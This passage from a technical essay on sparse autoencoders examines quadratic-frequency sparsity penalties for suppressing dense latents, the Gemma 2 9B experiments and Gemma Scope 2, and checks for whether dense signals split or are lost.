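The constant $s$ sets the firing frequency around which the squared term starts to matter. The squared term is negligible for latents that fire much less often than this, so their penalty is almost the ordinary L0 penalty, but it dominates for latents that fire much more often.

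Four latents that each fire on 5% of tokens have the same L0 penalty as one that fires on 17% and three that each fire on 1%, because the frequencies add up to 0.20 in both groups. With a frequency scale of 0.1, the squared terms add $4 \times 0.05^2/0.1 = 0.10$ to the even group and $(0.17^2 + 3 \times 0.01^2)/0.1 = 0.29$ to the uneven one. The total penalties are 0.30 and 0.49, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

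The penalty for one more firing is now $\lambda(1 + 2f_i/s)$. At a scale of $s = 0.1$, this is $1.002\lambda$ for a latent that fires 0.01% of the time, $3\lambda$ at 10%, and $7\lambda$ at 30%. Under the simple assumptions used above for the threshold, the activation of a latent at 30% must be $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, times as large as before for firing to lower the loss.

A simpler penalty would use $f_i^2$ alone, which removes the need to choose $s$. Smith and colleagues rejected it because

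$$\sum_i f_i^2 = n\bar{f}^2 + n\,\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

At a fixed mean, minimising this sum also minimises the variance, which pushes all latents towards the same frequency. Rare latents would almost disappear along with dense ones, because a rare latent could fire more often while barely increasing the sum. The linear term in the combined penalty prevents this.

The shape of the function decides which dictionaries a penalty favours. If the total frequency is fixed, a convex function such as $f + f^2/s$ is lowest when all latents fire equally often. A concave function favours an uneven dictionary. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a penalty that turns out to be concave in this sense. It applies a rescaled L1/L2 ratio to each latent's activations across a batch of $n$ tokens:

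$$\frac{\lVert z_i - b_i\rVert_1 / \lVert z_i - b_i\rVert_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

Here $b_i$ is an offset that each latent learns. If the offset is zero and the latent fires with equal strength on a fraction $f$ of the tokens, the ratio of norms is $\sqrt{fn}$, and for a large batch the penalty is about $\sqrt{f}$. The penalty rises with frequency at a decreasing rate, so one dense latent adds less to the total penalty than several moderately frequent ones. With the offset, a latent that takes the same nonzero value on most tokens can also count as sparse, even though it is dense by firing count.

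| Penalty on each latent | Four at 5% | One at 17%, three at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ (L0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $f + f^2/0.1$ | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| $f^2$ | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| $\sqrt{f}$ | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of firing, in bits | 1.15 | 0.90 |

The last row is the average number of bits needed to record which latents fired on a token, if they fire independently. One of the usual reasons for wanting sparsity is that it gives a short description, and the dictionary with the dense latent gives the shorter one. The calculation leaves out the bits needed to record how strongly each latent fired. But it shows that wanting a compact code is no reason to penalise dense latents, so the justification for the quadratic-frequency penalty has to come from its results.

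### The experiment on Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on the 131,000-latent SAEs for Gemma 2 9B described earlier, which they trained on instruction-tuning data. They tried two frequency scales, chosen to suppress latents with firing frequencies above about 10%, and compared the results with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

The penalty largely removed the high-frequency latents without visibly changing the rest of the histogram. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU loss, as expected, because the SAE no longer optimises for L0 alone. It was still better than with TopK or Gated SAEs, an advantage that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had feared losing.

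Unweighted averages of the interpretability scores showed no clear pattern. When Smith and colleagues weighted the scores by frequency, the new SAEs mostly did better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs were best at low L0. Smith and colleagues did not test steering or probing, and they were unsure whether the new penalty was an improvement overall.

### Splitting a dense signal

One of their concerns was that the penalty might split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as uninterpretable, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug." They added that Gated SAEs might be doing this too.

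The penalty rewards such a split. With a scale of 0.1, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens incurs a penalty of $0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2$. Ten latents with the same decoder direction, each firing on a different tenth of those tokens, incur a total penalty of $0.3 + 0.09 = 0.39$. The split can leave the reconstruction unchanged, and it does not make the model any easier to understand. Under an L0 penalty, the single latent and the ten pieces both incur 0.3, so splitting does not reduce the penalty. That may be one reason the dense features Anthropic examined had not split in such a large dictionary.

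Splitting each of 78 dense latents into ten would add 780 latents to the middle of the firing-frequency histogram, or 0.6% of a dictionary of 131,072. That change would be barely visible, so the unchanged shape that Smith and colleagues observed is compatible with splitting.

The frequency-weighted scores are some evidence against the worst case. If a latent with a frequency of 30% and a score of 0.2 split into ten latents at 3% with the same score, their total contribution to the weighted average would not change. So the higher averages mean that something became easier to explain. But the pieces could score higher even if the underlying signal is no clearer. For example, if one piece of a position signal fires only in legal text, a judge who reads "fires on legal text" can correctly predict zero for everything else and get a good rank correlation without knowing anything about position.

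A latent can also fire less often without splitting. Smith and colleagues let the penalty's gradient act only on the thresholds, so its direct effect is to cut off weak activations. If a latent fires on 40% of tokens, with activations spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising its threshold to 0.775 lowers its frequency to 9%. That is below the usual limit for a dense latent, but the remaining firings still contain 53% of the total squared activation. The latent's direction could be unchanged, with the weaker part of the signal represented by other latents or added to the reconstruction error.

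Sun and colleagues found that SAEs learn few dense latents once the dense subspace is removed from the activations, and they argue that this challenges the use of "ad-hoc" penalties to remove such latents. They prefer designs that set aside capacity for dense subspaces, or methods that look for sparsity in circuits or parameters. Rajamanoharan, who helped develop the quadratic-frequency penalty, is one of the co-authors.

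In their retraining experiment, Sun and colleagues removed the dense signals from the activations themselves. A penalty leaves the activations unchanged, so if a dictionary stopped representing those signals, the whole loss would appear in its reconstruction error. In the penalty experiment the error rose only slightly, so the SAEs with the new penalty probably still represented most of what the dense latents had carried. This inference is a little uncertain, because Sun and colleagues studied the last layer of a smaller Gemma model, and the dense latents in layer 20 of the 9B model could carry less variance. It also doesn't show whether the new representation is better. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and breaking those up would be an improvement.

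### Gemma Scope 2

Despite these doubts, Google DeepMind adopted a frequency penalty for Gemma Scope 2, its December 2025 release for the Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that every model in the release used the penalty and that it prevented high-frequency features from forming.

McDougall and colleagues changed the method slightly. Their main sparsity term is the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, $(\lVert z\rVert_0 - L_0^\star)^2$, which holds the mean frequency near $L_0^\star/n$. They add a secondary penalty on high-frequency latents, and an "aggressive" version of it removed every latent with a frequency above 10%. They present the ability to target such latents as an advantage of JumpReLU SAEs, but they do not argue that dense latents are noise or address the evidence that many are signals.

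The benefit of the frequency penalty is hard to measure from their results, because their evaluations compare SAEs of different widths and L0s, not SAEs with and without the penalty. A comparison with the first Gemma Scope would not isolate its effect either, because the language model and the main sparsity term also changed, and a Matryoshka loss was added. That loss trains successively larger parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which helps the SAE keep general latents alongside specific ones. It may also work against the frequency penalty, since the smallest part has to reconstruct every activation with few latents, and these would tend to fire often.

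In SAEs for four layers of Gemma 3 1B, latents that fired more often were still slightly harder for a language model to explain, even with the dense end of the histogram removed. Removing it only narrowed the range of frequencies over which this relation can be seen.

Many transcoders in the same release have an affine skip connection, a learned linear map from input to output that bypasses the latents. McDougall and colleagues found that it improved reconstruction. It also offers another way to handle dense signals, because any signal that the layer transforms linearly can pass through it without using latents. An SAE cannot use an unrestricted skip connection, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct its input and the connection would copy that input to the output. A connection limited to a few dimensions could work, and would be similar to the separate capacity for dense subspaces that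 Sun and colleagues propose.

### Reading a dense count that training has set

When a dictionary is trained with an effective frequency penalty, having few or no dense latents mostly confirms that the penalty worked. Like a low number of dead latents under an auxiliary loss, it is almost no evidence that the dictionary is sound. But a high number of dense latents would suggest that the penalty was too weak or that some direction was useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

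To find out what happened to the dense signals, one can train an ordinary SAE on the same layer and take an orthonormal basis $U$ for the subspace of its dense latents. The share of the variance in that subspace that the penalised SAE reconstructs is

$$R = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert U^\top(x - \hat{x})\rVert^2}{E\,\lVert U^\top(x - \mu)\rVert^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. If $R$ is much lower than for the ordinary SAE, the penalty has pushed part of the signal into the reconstruction error. That could damage other latents too, by causing the same kind of mixing as an L0 that is too low.

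If $R$ is about as high as before, the signal is still in the dictionary. It may be split among latents with similar decoder directions. To detect this, one can group such latents and count the tokens on which at least one member of a group fires. For example, if ten latents share a direction, each fires on 3% of tokens, and no two fire together, their combined frequency is 30%, so the direction is as dense as before. If no such group exists, many latents with different directions may each carry a little of the signal, which would be the hardest case to interpret.

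These checks matter most to people looking for signals like those Sun and colleagues found, such as position in the text or the model's confidence. Sorting latents by frequency will not find these signals in Gemma Scope 2. It makes more sense to look first for directions in the activations that correlate with position or with the entropy of the predictions, and then check which latents write to those directions.
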